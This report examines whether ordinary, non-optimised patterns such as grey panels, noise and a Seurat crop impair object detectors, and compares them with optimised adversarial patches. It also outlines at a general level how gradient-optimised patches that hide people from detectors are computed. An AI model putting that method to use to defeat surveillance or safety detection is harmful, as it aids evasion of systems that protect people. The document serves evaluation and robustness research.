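# Do ordinary, non-optimised visual patterns make object detectors fail?

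## How object detectors work and how they fail

An object detector is a program that finds and names the things in an image. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a class name ("person", "dog", "bus") and a score, usually between 0 and 1. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks. They are used in driving systems, robots and surveillance cameras, where missing an object can be serious.

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) tested whether detectors still draw a box around a person who is holding up a poster. Some of the posters were *optimised patches*, images computed to make a detector fail. The study used ten posters at 15 locations, two distances and two holding heights, and took 630 photographs, including some with no poster. Three of the posters were there for comparison: a white sheet, a crop of a painting by Georges Seurat, and an optimised patch held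 upside down. The optimised patches impaired detection more than these three did, on detectors that are now several generations old. This comparison leaves open how much a white sheet impairs detection, and how it does so. Answering that requires knowing how a detector makes, scores and discards its boxes.

### From pixels to a list of boxes

The image first passes through a *backbone*, a network that turns pixels into a *feature map* without yet locating or naming any objects. The feature map is a grid, coarser than the image, in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing the visual content around that spot.

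The detector next evaluates several candidate boxes of different sizes and proportions at every cell of the grid. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) count 163,206 candidates for a 640 by 480 image in the detector RetinaNet. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, filters its candidates early and passes on 1,000.

The network then adjusts the position and size of each candidate and scores it. In YOLO detectors, the score is the product of two numbers, as *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) describes for an early version. The first, *objectness*, estimates whether the box contains any object. The second, the class probability, estimates which class the object is, given that there is one. A box with objectness 0.80 and a "person" probability of 0.65 scores 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52. The detector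 discards every box that scores below a *confidence threshold* set by the user.

Usually many boxes on the same object survive, and *non-maximum suppression* (NMS) reduces their number. It ranks the boxes of a class by score, keeps the top one, deletes every box that overlaps it heavily, and repeats this with the next remaining box. It measures overlap by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1. Shifting one of them sideways by a third of its width lowers the IoU to 0.5, the usual cut-off for deleting a box.

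All this redundancy works in the detector's favour. Hundreds or thousands of candidates may overlap one person, and as Wu and colleagues point out, if a pattern ruins the score of one candidate, NMS simply picks another. To erase the person, the pattern has to push *all* of them below the threshold. (They are not independent, though. Neighbouring candidates draw on much the same part of the feature map, so whatever lowers one score probably lowers the next one too.)

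### The detectors in current use

In the classic *two-stage* detector, Faster R-CNN (2015), one part of the network proposes regions that may contain something and another part classifies them. *One-stage* detectors, such as the YOLO models, skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes over the whole grid at once, which is faster. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a current YOLO model, YOLO26, in five sizes. The model has two output branches. The optional branch works as described above, with 8,400 candidates and NMS. The default branch returns at most 300 detections and needs no NMS, because training matches each real object with a single prediction.

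*Transformer* detectors start from a limited set of "queries", each of which can yield one box. Training again pairs every object with exactly one prediction, so these detectors don't need NMS either. RF-DETR is a recent example. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) report that its largest version was the first real-time detector to pass 60 points of average precision (a measure explained below) on COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 object classes.

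All of these come with a fixed list of classes. An *open-vocabulary* detector, such as Grounding DINO or the YOLO26 offshoot YOLOE-26, takes its class names as text when it runs. YOLOE-26 turns the word "person" into a list of numbers, compares it with the list for each location in the image, and converts the match into a score. The threshold then works as before, but the class score now depends on a learned link between language and pictures.

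### Why pixels outside the box matter

A box around a person suggests that the score depends on what is inside the box. It generally doesn't, or not only. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the *receptive field* of a unit in a network as the region of the input image that can affect the unit's value. A convolution, the basic operation of most backbones, computes each new value from a small window of old ones, often 3 by 3. After one such layer a value depends on 3 pixels across, after two layers on 5, after three on 7. Real backbones stack many more layers and shrink the grid in between, which multiplies the width. In YOLO, according to Saha and colleagues, the units that score the boxes end up with receptive fields spanning the whole image. (The older R-CNN ran the network separately on each cropped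 region, and so made no use of the surroundings. It was also slower and less accurate.)

The pixels in a receptive field do not all weigh the same. Take the three-layer stack along a single line of pixels, with every weight equal to one. The centre pixel reaches the output by 7 paths, the pixels next to it by 6, the next by 3 and the outermost by 1. Luo and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that with many layers this profile approaches a bell curve. In a network for labelling street scenes, the theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide, while the part with a noticeable influence measured about 100 pixels before training and almost 150 after. So one would expect a pattern right next to a person to matter more than one in the far corner. I would not lean too hard on the 150, however

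The effective receptive field describes the response to very small changes in pixel values, so it may not predict the effect of a large, bright poster. Distance within the image also limits influence less in transformers. RF-DETR's backbone, for example, includes attention layers with no window restriction, in which any part of the image can influence any other.

In one image from *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018), the YOLOv3 detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the bounding box did not change the label. Blacking out the non-cat pixels inside the box as well changed it to "cat". Then filling the area outside the box with random noise changed it to "dog". The cat's own pixels were the same throughout. This is a single image and an old detector, but it shows that the label a detector gives an object can depend on pixels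 outside that object.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also suggest NMS as a second possible cause of such *non-local effects*, though they did not isolate it. Suppose box A used to suppress an overlapping box B. If an added object covers part of A's object and A's score collapses, B survives. B may then suppress a box C that used to survive, and so on across the image. Detectors without NMS can't have this chain reaction, though their receptive fields are just as wide.

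### Four ways to fail

A detector can fail to report an object that is present (a *missed detection*, or false negative), report an object that is not there (a *false detection*, or false positive), give an object the wrong class, or misplace the box. *TIDE* (Bolya et al., 2020) presents a toolbox that sorts errors in a similar way, with extra categories for duplicates and for boxes that are wrong in both class and position. The boundaries between these errors are set by convention, and *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji, 2026) lists the usual ones: a box whose IoU with every real object is below 0.10 is a false detection on background, a box of the right class with an IoU from 0.10 up to 0.50 is misplaced, and a box with an IoU of 0.50 or more but the wrong class is misclassified. A misplaced box can count as two errors, because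 it is a false positive and may also leave the real object without a match.

Missed detections are especially troublesome for people who rely on a detector's output. In *AegisBench*, a test of drone-based search for missing people, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) note that an operator can notice a misplaced box, but a frame with an undetected person looks exactly like an empty frame.

The type of failure also says less about its cause than one might think. Miller and colleagues looked inside Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet and distinguished five origins of a missed detection:

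- no candidate box covers the object well enough;
- the adjustment step moves a good box off the object;
- a well-placed box gets a high score for another class;
- no well-placed box gets a high enough score for any class;
- NMS deletes a well-placed box in favour of a badly placed one with a higher score.

One study found that the errors TIDE labels "misplaced box" came mostly from the classifier, not from the part of the network that positions boxes. So when a pattern appears to shift a box, it may instead have lowered the scores of better-placed boxes.

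### A small change in score, a large change in output

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports the earlier box, which scored 0.52. If the person then picks up a patterned board, objectness might stay at 0.80 while the "person" probability falls from 0.65 to 0.60. The score drops to 0.48 and the detector no longer reports the person, although very little has changed inside the network.

How severe these failures look depends on the measure. *Recall* is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its boxes that are correct. Both require a fixed score threshold. *Average precision* (AP) does not. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, traced by going down the list of boxes from the highest score to the lowest. *DART* (2024) gives the formal definition, in which the precision counted at recall *r* is the highest precision at any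 recall of *r* or more. The mean of AP over all classes is mAP. The COCO version also averages over ten IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95, while mAP50 uses only 0.50.

Here is an invented example with four people in the test set.

| Situation | Scores of the boxes on the four people | Scores of false boxes | Recall at 0.5 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.52 | 0.30 | 100% | 1.00 |
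| Pattern lowers one score | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.48 | 0.30 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Pattern attracts a false box | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.52 | 0.95, 0.30 | 100% | 0.80 |

In the middle row, recall drops by a quarter but AP does not change, because AP depends only on the order of the boxes, which stays the same. In the bottom row, every person is still detected, but a false box now ranks first, so precision never exceeds four in five and AP falls to 0.80. Saha and colleagues had this second problem in their patch experiments, and deleted false boxes at the patch's location before computing AP so that a fall in AP would mean missed objects.

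Real evaluations resemble the table because they count boxes with very low scores. Robinson and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.01, and Saha and colleagues used 0.005. A user in the field has to choose one threshold, and *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) gives 0.5 as an example. AP and counts at a fixed threshold can rank detectors differently. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), YOLO11n had the highest COCO-style AP. At a fixed threshold of 0.05, it found 1,465 apples and missed 46, but produced 920 false boxes. YOLOv10n found 1,445 and missed 66, with 745 false boxes, which gave it a better balance of precision and recall.

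Recall and AP are more useful together. If a pattern lowers recall but not AP, the lost objects probably had scores near the confidence threshold, whereas the threshold can't explain a collapse in both. Vinaykumar and Kamasani set their thresholds on clean images, never retuned them, and also reported mAP50, which doesn't depend on a confidence threshold. When they simulated a loss of about 4.5 stops of light, recall fell to zero for all three detectors they tested, and mAP50 collapsed too.

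Research on patches also uses the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the detector fails in the way the attacker wanted. Wu and colleagues count a success when no box appears for the person, a partial success when a box covers less than half of the person, and a failure when the detector finds the person. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates alongside AP and distinguishes attacks that hide an object from attacks that make one appear. With a white sheet there is no attacker, so the same number is a failure rate. It needs a baseline because detectors miss some people even when no poster is present.

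### The same scene with and without the pattern

To test whether a pattern causes failures, the rest of this report compares a detector's output on the same scene with and without the pattern, and attributes only the difference to the pattern. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, state this as a rule for added objects. Let *i* be an image, *i′* the same image with an extra object pasted in where it overlaps nothing, and *d* the detector. Then *d*(*i′*), without the entry for the pasted object, should equal *d*(*i*). They check this by treating *d*(*i*) as if it were the correct answer and requiring an mAP of 100%. The method needs no human labels, and an object that the detector misses in both versions doesn't count against the pattern.

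Pasting a pattern into an image leaves every pixel outside the pattern unchanged, but between photographs people shift their weight and the light changes, so a physical experiment needs repeated shots of each condition. It also needs a *control patch*, a plain patch of the same size in the same place, to separate the effect of the pattern's appearance from the effect of covering part of the person.

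A with-and-without test still depends on the score threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a box whose score drops from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as a failure, while one whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.55 does not, even though its score fell ten times as far. The test is therefore most useful when the experimenters publish the scores as well as the boxes.

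## What makes a pattern non-optimised

A *non-optimised pattern* is one whose appearance nobody adjusted using the output of any detector. A white sheet qualifies, but a poster whose colours someone kept changing until a person vanished from the detector's output does not, even if it ends up looking like ordinary wallpaper. A with-and-without test can't distinguish the two kinds of pattern, because it shows only whether a pattern changes the detector's output, not how the pattern was made.

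Unlike some other definitions, this one ignores motive. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an "adversarial example" as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Under that definition, someone who pulls a bag over a stop sign to fool a detector has made an adversarial example, even though the pattern is non-optimised.

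The same paper gives a good reason to care about procedure, though. A procedure that doesn't depend on the detector defines a fixed pool of patterns. Developers can sample from the pool, measure how often the detector fails, and retrain it. If the procedure does depend on the detector, the patterns change whenever the detector does, so there is no fixed pool to sample. The rate at which a detector misses people in printed shirts is therefore fairly stable, while its failure rate on optimised patches depends on how hard someone has worked to fool it.

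### Degrees of optimisation

The detector's output can influence an experiment well before it sets any pixels. The table runs from no influence to total influence.

| How the pattern came about | What the detector's output decided | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Nothing | A white sheet |
| Drawn at random | Nothing | A square of random noise |
| Chosen by eye | Nothing directly, but the chooser may know what has worked before | A painting that resembles an optimised patch |
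| Worst of N tries | Which finished pattern gets reported | The most damaging of 50 posters |
| Placed by a search | The position | A cut-out object slid across an image until something fails |
| Found by querying the detector | The appearance, by trial and error | A print altered step by step, keeping each change that lowers the score |
| Computed with gradients | The value of every pixel | An optimised patch |

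Only the querying and gradient rows involve adjusting a pattern's appearance, so patterns from the other rows are non-optimised. But if researchers used the detector to select the pattern or its position, the detector's failures are weaker evidence about patterns in general, and they should report the selection.

One rough way to compare degrees of optimisation is to count how much information can pass from the detector into the pattern. Choosing the worst of 50 posters passes on at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Choosing the worst of the 16.7 million colours a screen can display passes on at most 24 bits. A colour patch of 250 by 150 pixels holds 112,500 values of 8 bits each, so a gradient method can pass on up to 900,000 bits.

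An attack that uses more information about a model doesn't always do more damage. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated and shifted images to fool *classifiers*, networks that name a whole image without locating anything in it. Trying every combination of angle and shift on a grid worked much better than following the gradient, because the classifier's error has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and a gradient method gets stuck on one of them.

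### How a gradient method computes a patch

The *gradient* lists, for each pixel value in the patch, how fast the detector's scores would change if that value rose slightly. A computer calculates the whole list in one backward run through the network, rather than testing all 112,500 values one at a time.

Wu and colleagues started with a patch of random noise and 10,000 photographs containing people. The detector first found the people in a small batch of photographs. A program then pasted the patch onto each person, randomly varying its brightness, contrast, angle and position so that it would still work under real viewing conditions. The detector ran again on the altered photographs, and a formula reduced its scores to a single number, the *loss*. The program then slightly adjusted every pixel in the patch in the direction that lowered the loss. These steps were repeated batch after batch,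 for 400 passes through the photographs.

The main part of the loss is the sum, over all candidate boxes *i*, of max(*S*ᵢ + 1, 0)², where *S*ᵢ is a raw score that is positive when the detector classifies the box as containing a person. A box with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, one at 0 adds 1, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. The method therefore focuses on lowering the scores of the boxes most likely to be detected as a person, and ignores those already far below the threshold. This is how a single patch can suppress hundreds of overlapping boxes.

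Optimisation also fits a patch to its training conditions, sometimes very closely. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) optimised patches against the older detector YOLOv3. They measured success as the average share of objects that the detector finds next to a white patch but misses when the optimised patch replaces it. A patch trained only at the centre of the image had a success rate of 95% there, but about 18% when shifted by as little as one pixel. Training at random positions gave a rate of 72.1%. Starting the optimisation from a black, white, grey or noise image made no clear difference.

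### Hard cases

Wu and colleagues used an upside-down poster to test whether any texture of that kind would work. Its pixels had still been optimised against a detector, though not for that orientation. If it had hidden people well, leftover optimisation could have been the reason, so success would have been harder to interpret than failure. It hid people poorly, which suggests that ordinary textures with a similar look would too.

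A patch computed for one detector still counts as optimised when it is tested on another, because detectors share weaknesses. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) computed a patch on an early YOLO model and pasted it into the test images of Faster R-CNN. The mAP of Faster R-CNN fell from 75.10 to 1.72.

Another test used a patch that Google researchers had computed to make classifiers output "toaster". In the example shown, Faster R-CNN still recognised all the objects. This patch is non-optimised under a literal reading of the definition, since no detector was used to compute it. But classifiers and detectors often share a backbone design, so it is safer to report such patches separately from ordinary patterns like wallpaper.

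Wu and colleagues tested a plain grey patch and another in the single colour that did the most damage to YOLOv2. The second patch is strictly speaking optimised, since the detector's output determined its colour. But the optimisation covered only three numbers (the amounts of red, green and blue), and the patch did about as much harm as the grey one. They also used a crop of a Seurat painting. Seurat painted it in the 1880s, so no detector influenced it, but the crop resembles their most effective patch. Even without optimisation, a person's knowledge of what works on a detector can influence which control patch they pick.

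A photograph collected because a model got it wrong is still non-optimised, since nobody altered its pixels. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model gets the input wrong. They illustrate it with "Not Hotdog", a phone app that judges whether a picture shows a hot dog. People on Twitter had fooled the app with unaltered everyday objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone. A collection like this proves that errors exist, but it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary photographs cause them.

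### One failure in N tries

Suppose a share *p* of a pattern's possible placements makes the detector miss a person. The chance that N independent placements are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^N, so the chance of at least one missed detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. With *p* = 0.045 and N = 50, that is 1 − 0.955^50, or about 90%.

| Share of placements that cause a failure | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 500 tries |
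|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 4.5% | 4.5% | 37% | 90% | over 99.9% |

An experimenter who tries 50 placements of a pattern and publishes the most striking result will find an effect about nine times out of ten, even if just over 95% of placements do nothing. Conversely, 50 tries without a failure do not show that failures are very rare, because a pattern that makes the detector fail in almost 6% of placements still has about a 5% chance of causing no failures in 50 independent tries.

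Gilmer and colleagues drew a straight line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits and tested them on a classifier trained to withstand small changes. The median number of tries needed to cause an error was 6. If every digit were equally vulnerable, *p*, the chance that a single try causes an error, would be roughly 11 to 13%.

The formula only works if the tries are independent, and neighbouring placements are not. When a poster moves one pixel to the left, most of the candidate boxes still cover most of the same pixels. Suppose the 50 placements fall into five clusters of ten, and every placement within a cluster gives the same result. That leaves only five independent tries, and the chance of a failure drops from 90% to about 21%.

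Neighbouring placements aren't exact copies either. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) cites a finding by Azulay and Weiss that shifting an image by a single pixel can severely change a classifier's confidence. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) reports large gaps between the best and worst mAP found by shifting the test images, even by one pixel, on several detectors of the time. The number of independent tries is therefore between the number of clusters and the number of placements.

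*p* also varies between scenes. An average of 4.5% could mean 4.5% in every scene, or 45% in a tenth of the scenes and zero in the rest. With 50 independent tries per scene, a search would find a failure in about 90% of scenes in the first case and about 10% in the second.

Showing that a failure exists does not show that failures are common. Engstrom and colleagues tested each image under a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift, and counted it as correctly classified only if the model classified it correctly under all of them. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from 76% to 31% on the larger ImageNet photographs. Random transformations from the same range reduced accuracy by up to 30%. They also define an attack called "worst-of-*k*", which draws *k* random transformations and keeps the most damaging. At *k* = 1, as *Invariance-inducing regularization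 using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) points out, this is a random transformation. As *k* grows, it approaches the full grid search.

### Why optimisation should matter

Simple geometry suggests that optimised patches should be far more damaging than random ones. Suppose the detector's score is a *linear* function of the patch, meaning a weighted sum *w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d, where *x* lists the patch's *d* pixel values and *w* lists their weights. Suppose also that the patch changes by a length *r*, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

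The most damaging change of length *r* points directly opposite to *w* and lowers the score by *r*‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. A random change of the same length usually has a much smaller effect, because its squared length *r*² is spread, on average, evenly over *d* perpendicular directions, only one of which lies along *w*. The part along *w* therefore typically has a length of about *r*/√*d*, and the change is equally likely to raise or lower the score, by about *r*‖*w*‖/√*d*.

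An optimised change to a patch moves the detector's score √*d* times as far as a random change of the same length typically does, where *d* is the number of colour values in the patch. For a 250 by 150 colour patch, *d* is 112,500 and the ratio is about 335. If the optimised change lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.45, the random change typically moves it by 0.0015.

Trying many random patches hardly narrows the gap between random and optimised ones. The most damaging of a million random changes does about five times as much damage as a typical one, but is still about 70 times weaker than the optimised change. The selection formula is little help for finding failures if *p* is practically zero.

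### Where the argument weakens

A patch replaces the pixels beneath it, often with very different values, so *r* can be large. Then *r*‖*w*‖/√*d* may be enough to push an object's score below the threshold if it was barely above it. Covering part of a person also removes evidence, whatever the patch looks like. The derivation compares patches with one another, so it does not account for the harm they all do by hiding part of the person.

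Detectors are also nonlinear. The best direction shifts as the patch changes, and it differs for each candidate box. Gradient methods handle this by taking many small steps and recomputing the direction each time, but the factor of 335 holds only where the linear approximation holds.

For the patterns people actually meet, the most serious objection is that natural images are not random directions in pixel space, which look like television static. Neighbouring pixels are related in stripes, spots and plain panels, and training on photographs tunes a detector to such regularities. A leopard print could easily line up with *w* far better than static does. A panel of one colour has 3 free values instead of 112,500. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues' grey patch did more damage than their random noise.

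### Random error and worst-case error

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of the geometric argument that does not assume a linear classifier. To alter the classifier's answer, a change in a random direction has to be about √*d* times as long as the smallest change that would alter it. The proof requires the *decision boundary*, the surface in image space where the classifier's answer changes, to be nearly flat on the relevant scale.

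The paper also covers partial searches, which look for the most damaging combination of *m* random directions. The change then has to be only about √(*d*/*m*) times as long as *r*\*, or 10 times as long when *m* is 1% of *d*. On four combinations of network and image set, the average measured lengths were within 10% of the formula for values of *m* from *d* down to *d*/100. These tests support the formula for partial searches, but even the smallest *m* was far from a single random direction, where the flatness condition is also most demanding.

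A little optimisation can thus have a large effect. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues combined copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, and used the classifier's output to set the strength of each copy. The overlay was invisible to the eye and changed the classifier's answer to "pineapple". Although it consisted entirely of ordinary words, it was an optimised pattern.

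Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reasoned from errors in random noise to worst-case errors. For a linear classifier, the distance from an image to the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the strength of the noise per pixel value, μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original, while a typical noisy copy is about 5.54 away (0.1 × √3,072).

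Real networks came close to this prediction. An ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", at a distance of about 31.4. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a gradient search found one at 0.189. Ford and colleagues also apply a theorem that holds for any classifier, however curved its boundary. If a share μ of noisy copies produces errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem does not guarantee that the clean original is that close to an error.

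So frequent random errors imply that worst-case errors are close by, but the existence of a worst-case error is much weaker evidence that random errors are frequent. If the nearest error in the CIFAR-10 example were at a distance of 0.6 instead of 0.23, an optimised change could still be nine times shorter than typical noise, but random noise would cause an error only about once in a billion tries. An optimised patch can therefore work even if ordinary patterns are almost harmless.

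It is doubtful how far any of this carries over from noise to structured patterns, and Ford and colleagues' own results give two reasons for caution. Training a classifier on optimised changes made it more robust to noise, but its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast was 55.3%, against 85.7% for the ordinary classifier. In another test, a classifier trained on noise was 57% accurate on very noisy images. Compressing those images, a change that people can hardly see and that nobody designed to fool a classifier, cut its accuracy to 10%.

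Gilmer and colleagues conclude from this connection between random and worst-case errors that a model that makes mistakes over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a separate passage of the same paper. He thinks the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant, and that security depends on factors including how easily an attacker can find an error, whether it is repeatable and whether other models share it. His example is a simple one-step gradient attack, whose results occupy zero volume among all possible images but fool most undefended models with very high probability.

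Goodfellow holds that, without an attacker, what matters is how often errors occur, and he wants test sets to resemble the conditions of actual use. For ordinary patterns, that means weighting each failure rate by how often the pattern appears. If one person in a million wore a shirt print that always hid the wearer, and one person in five carried a type of bag that hid the carrier 1% of the time, the bag would cause 2,000 times as many missed detections as the shirt.

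## Patches laid over an object

A poster in front of a person can lower a detector's score by hiding part of the body and by adding its own shapes and colours to the picture. The *occlusion effect* is the part of a failure caused by hiding the body, regardless of what covers it, and the *pattern effect* is the part caused by the poster's appearance. Comparisons with control patches separate the two.

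Most of these comparisons come from papers on attacks, which use a non-optimised patch as a control to show that an optimised patch does more than block the view. The control therefore usually gets one row in a table and a sentence of comment.

### Random noise

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) pasted patches onto people in the INRIA pedestrian photographs and ran the detector YOLOv2 on the results. They centred each patch on a person's bounding box and made small random changes to its size, angle, brightness and contrast. The reference boxes were those YOLOv2 drew on the unaltered photographs, so recall without a patch is 100%.

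At a confidence threshold of 0.4, a patch of random noise lowered recall to 87.14%, hiding about one person in eight. The best optimised patch lowered recall to 26.46%, hiding nearly three in four. Another optimised patch, designed to lower only the "person" class score, left recall at 77.58%, less than ten points below random noise.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, found an even smaller effect of noise with the same detector and photographs. AP was 96.23 with a noise patch and 17.75 with their optimised patch. The clean value is again about 100 by construction, because they counted only people whom YOLOv2 had detected with a confidence above 0.5. On photographs from COCO, AP with the noise patch was lower, at 89.18, which they attributed to the many incomplete human figures in that set. That seems reasonable, since a patch leaves less of a person visible when their legs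 are already out of the frame.

The same study also tested the pattern effect by masking random parts of each patch, imitating a hand or a bag in front of a poster. Masking part of a poster doesn't uncover the person behind it, so the occlusion effect should stay roughly the same. With 30% masked, AP under the noise patch was still 95.52, but under the patch from Thys and colleagues it rose from 18.55 to 74.72. Some of this rise came from random changes in lighting and angle, which the masked tests also included and which raised AP to 32.87 on their own. Most of that patch's effect evidently depended on its exact appearance.

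In *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead compared YOLOv3's boxes with human labels on 4,000 test images. The detector missed 17.83% of people without a patch, 21.76% with a noise patch, and 91.12% with one made by Thys and colleagues' method. The noise patch raised the miss rate by 4.4 percentage points for people who appeared tallest in the image, 3.0 for those of medium height and 4.3 for the smallest. Size may have made so little difference because the patch shrank along with the person.

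### Plain grey and a painting

The study by Wu and colleagues has the fullest set of controls. Their patches measured 250 by 150 pixels, roughly the proportions of a human trunk, and a program rescaled them to fit inside each person's bounding box. Faces, hands and legs stayed visible. The table gives person AP for four of their detectors. R50-C4 and R50-FPN are both versions of Faster R-CNN, but R50-FPN also combines feature maps of several resolutions.

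| Detector | No patch | Random noise | Plain grey | Seurat crop | Patch optimised for this detector | Share of the loss that grey also causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 43.4 | 10.7 | 29% |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 62.6 | 17.8 | 25% |
| R50-C4 | 78.7 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 47.9 | 24.5 | 61% |
| R50-FPN | 82.2 | 59.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 23.5 | 55% |

The last column is a simple decomposition:

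share = (clean AP − grey AP) / (clean AP − optimised AP)

On YOLOv2, the optimised patch lowers the score from 63.6 to 10.7, a drop of 52.9 points. A grey panel lowers it to 48.0, a drop of 15.6 points, or 29% of the optimised patch's effect. On R50-C4, a Faster R-CNN model, the grey panel causes a drop of 32.8 points and the optimised patch 54.2, so 61% of what looks like a successful attack also occurs with a plain grey rectangle.

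YOLOv2 loses 18% of its AP with the noise patch here, more than in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. This may be partly because the two studies counted different people. A test that includes only people detected with a confidence above 0.5 leaves out the doubtful cases, which a slight drop in score is most likely to affect.

The Seurat crop, which shows people and umbrellas, lowers AP more than grey on both YOLO models and less than grey on both versions of Faster R-CNN. The same is true for the copies of all four detectors that Wu and colleagues retrained. They conclude only that the painting is not consistently better than grey. The detector could also draw extra "person" boxes on the painted figures, which would lower AP in a way that a grey panel can't.

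### Problems with the decomposition

Grey is itself a pattern, and replacing it with noise in the formula lowers the share attributed to occlusion from 29% to 22% on YOLOv2 and from 61% to 47% on R50-C4. By definition, the occlusion effect is common to all covers of the same size and position, so it can't be larger than the smallest loss any of them causes. Noise therefore gives a better upper limit than grey, and some other cover, such as a panel printed with a photograph of an ordinary shirt, might give a lower one still.

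A black square has the same problem, because it removes information but also has a colour, a shape and four sharp edges. *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (2023) sets the covered squares to zero in its occlusion test and treats this as a loss of information.

The exact shade of a plain panel seems to matter little. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tried 11 levels of grey on the more recent detector YOLOv10b, and AP varied with a standard deviation below 0.01. Texture may matter more. *OASIC* (2026) reports that, for classifiers, vegetation and rubble in front of an object lowered accuracy more than smoke or uniform grey did. Grey therefore falls between the mildest and most harmful kinds of cover, and is a reasonable substitute for a blank panel but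 not for occlusion in general.

The share also depends on how good the attack is. The noise patch of Thys and colleagues caused a loss of 12.86 points. That is 17% of the 73.54 points lost with their best optimised patch, but 57% of the 22.42 points lost with the weak one that targeted the class score, even though the detector, the people and the noise are the same in both comparisons. For someone who wants to know what a blank panel does, the points lost are more informative than the share.

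Finally, the subtraction works only if the two effects add up, and they don't when detection depends on a threshold. Suppose a person scores 0.80, the threshold is 0.50, and hiding the trunk and adding the pattern each lower the score by 0.20. Either effect alone leaves the score at 0.60, so the detector still finds the person. Together they lower it to 0.40, and the detector misses the person. A comparison with a plain panel would attribute this failure entirely to the pattern, although both effects were needed.

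### A grey panel on other kinds of object

Wu and colleagues repeated the test on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, an older set of everyday photographs. They included the grey panel to rule out occlusion as the explanation for the losses. These are some of the AP values:

| Class | No patch | Plain grey | Patch optimised to hide people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 77.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Dog | 84.9 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
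| Horse | 84.5 | 22.7 | 8.3 |
| Bus | 82.9 | 26.9 | 13.5 |
| Person | 83.3 | 35.8 | 5.5 |
| Television | 75.4 | 61.8 | 12.4 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 75.4 | 18.0 | 5.3 |

For most classes, the grey panel results do not rule out occlusion as the cause of the lost points. Averaged over the 20 classes, the panel causes a loss of 57.4 points, which is 82% of the 70.1 points lost with the optimised patch. On aeroplanes, the patch causes a loss only one point larger than the panel does. People and televisions are the exceptions, because the panel reduces their detection much less than the patch does.

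The team also optimised a patch to hide horses. It lowered horse AP from 84.5 to 27.9, but a plain grey patch lowered it further, to 22.7. Grey did more damage than the horse patch in 10 of the 20 classes. Without the grey patch for comparison, the optimised patch would have looked like an impressive attack.

The paper's text doesn't name the detector behind these figures, but it was probably a version of Faster R-CNN, which the study used for its other tests on these photographs. The text also doesn't describe any change in placement for the new classes, so the program presumably scaled a trunk-shaped panel to each object's box, as it did for people.

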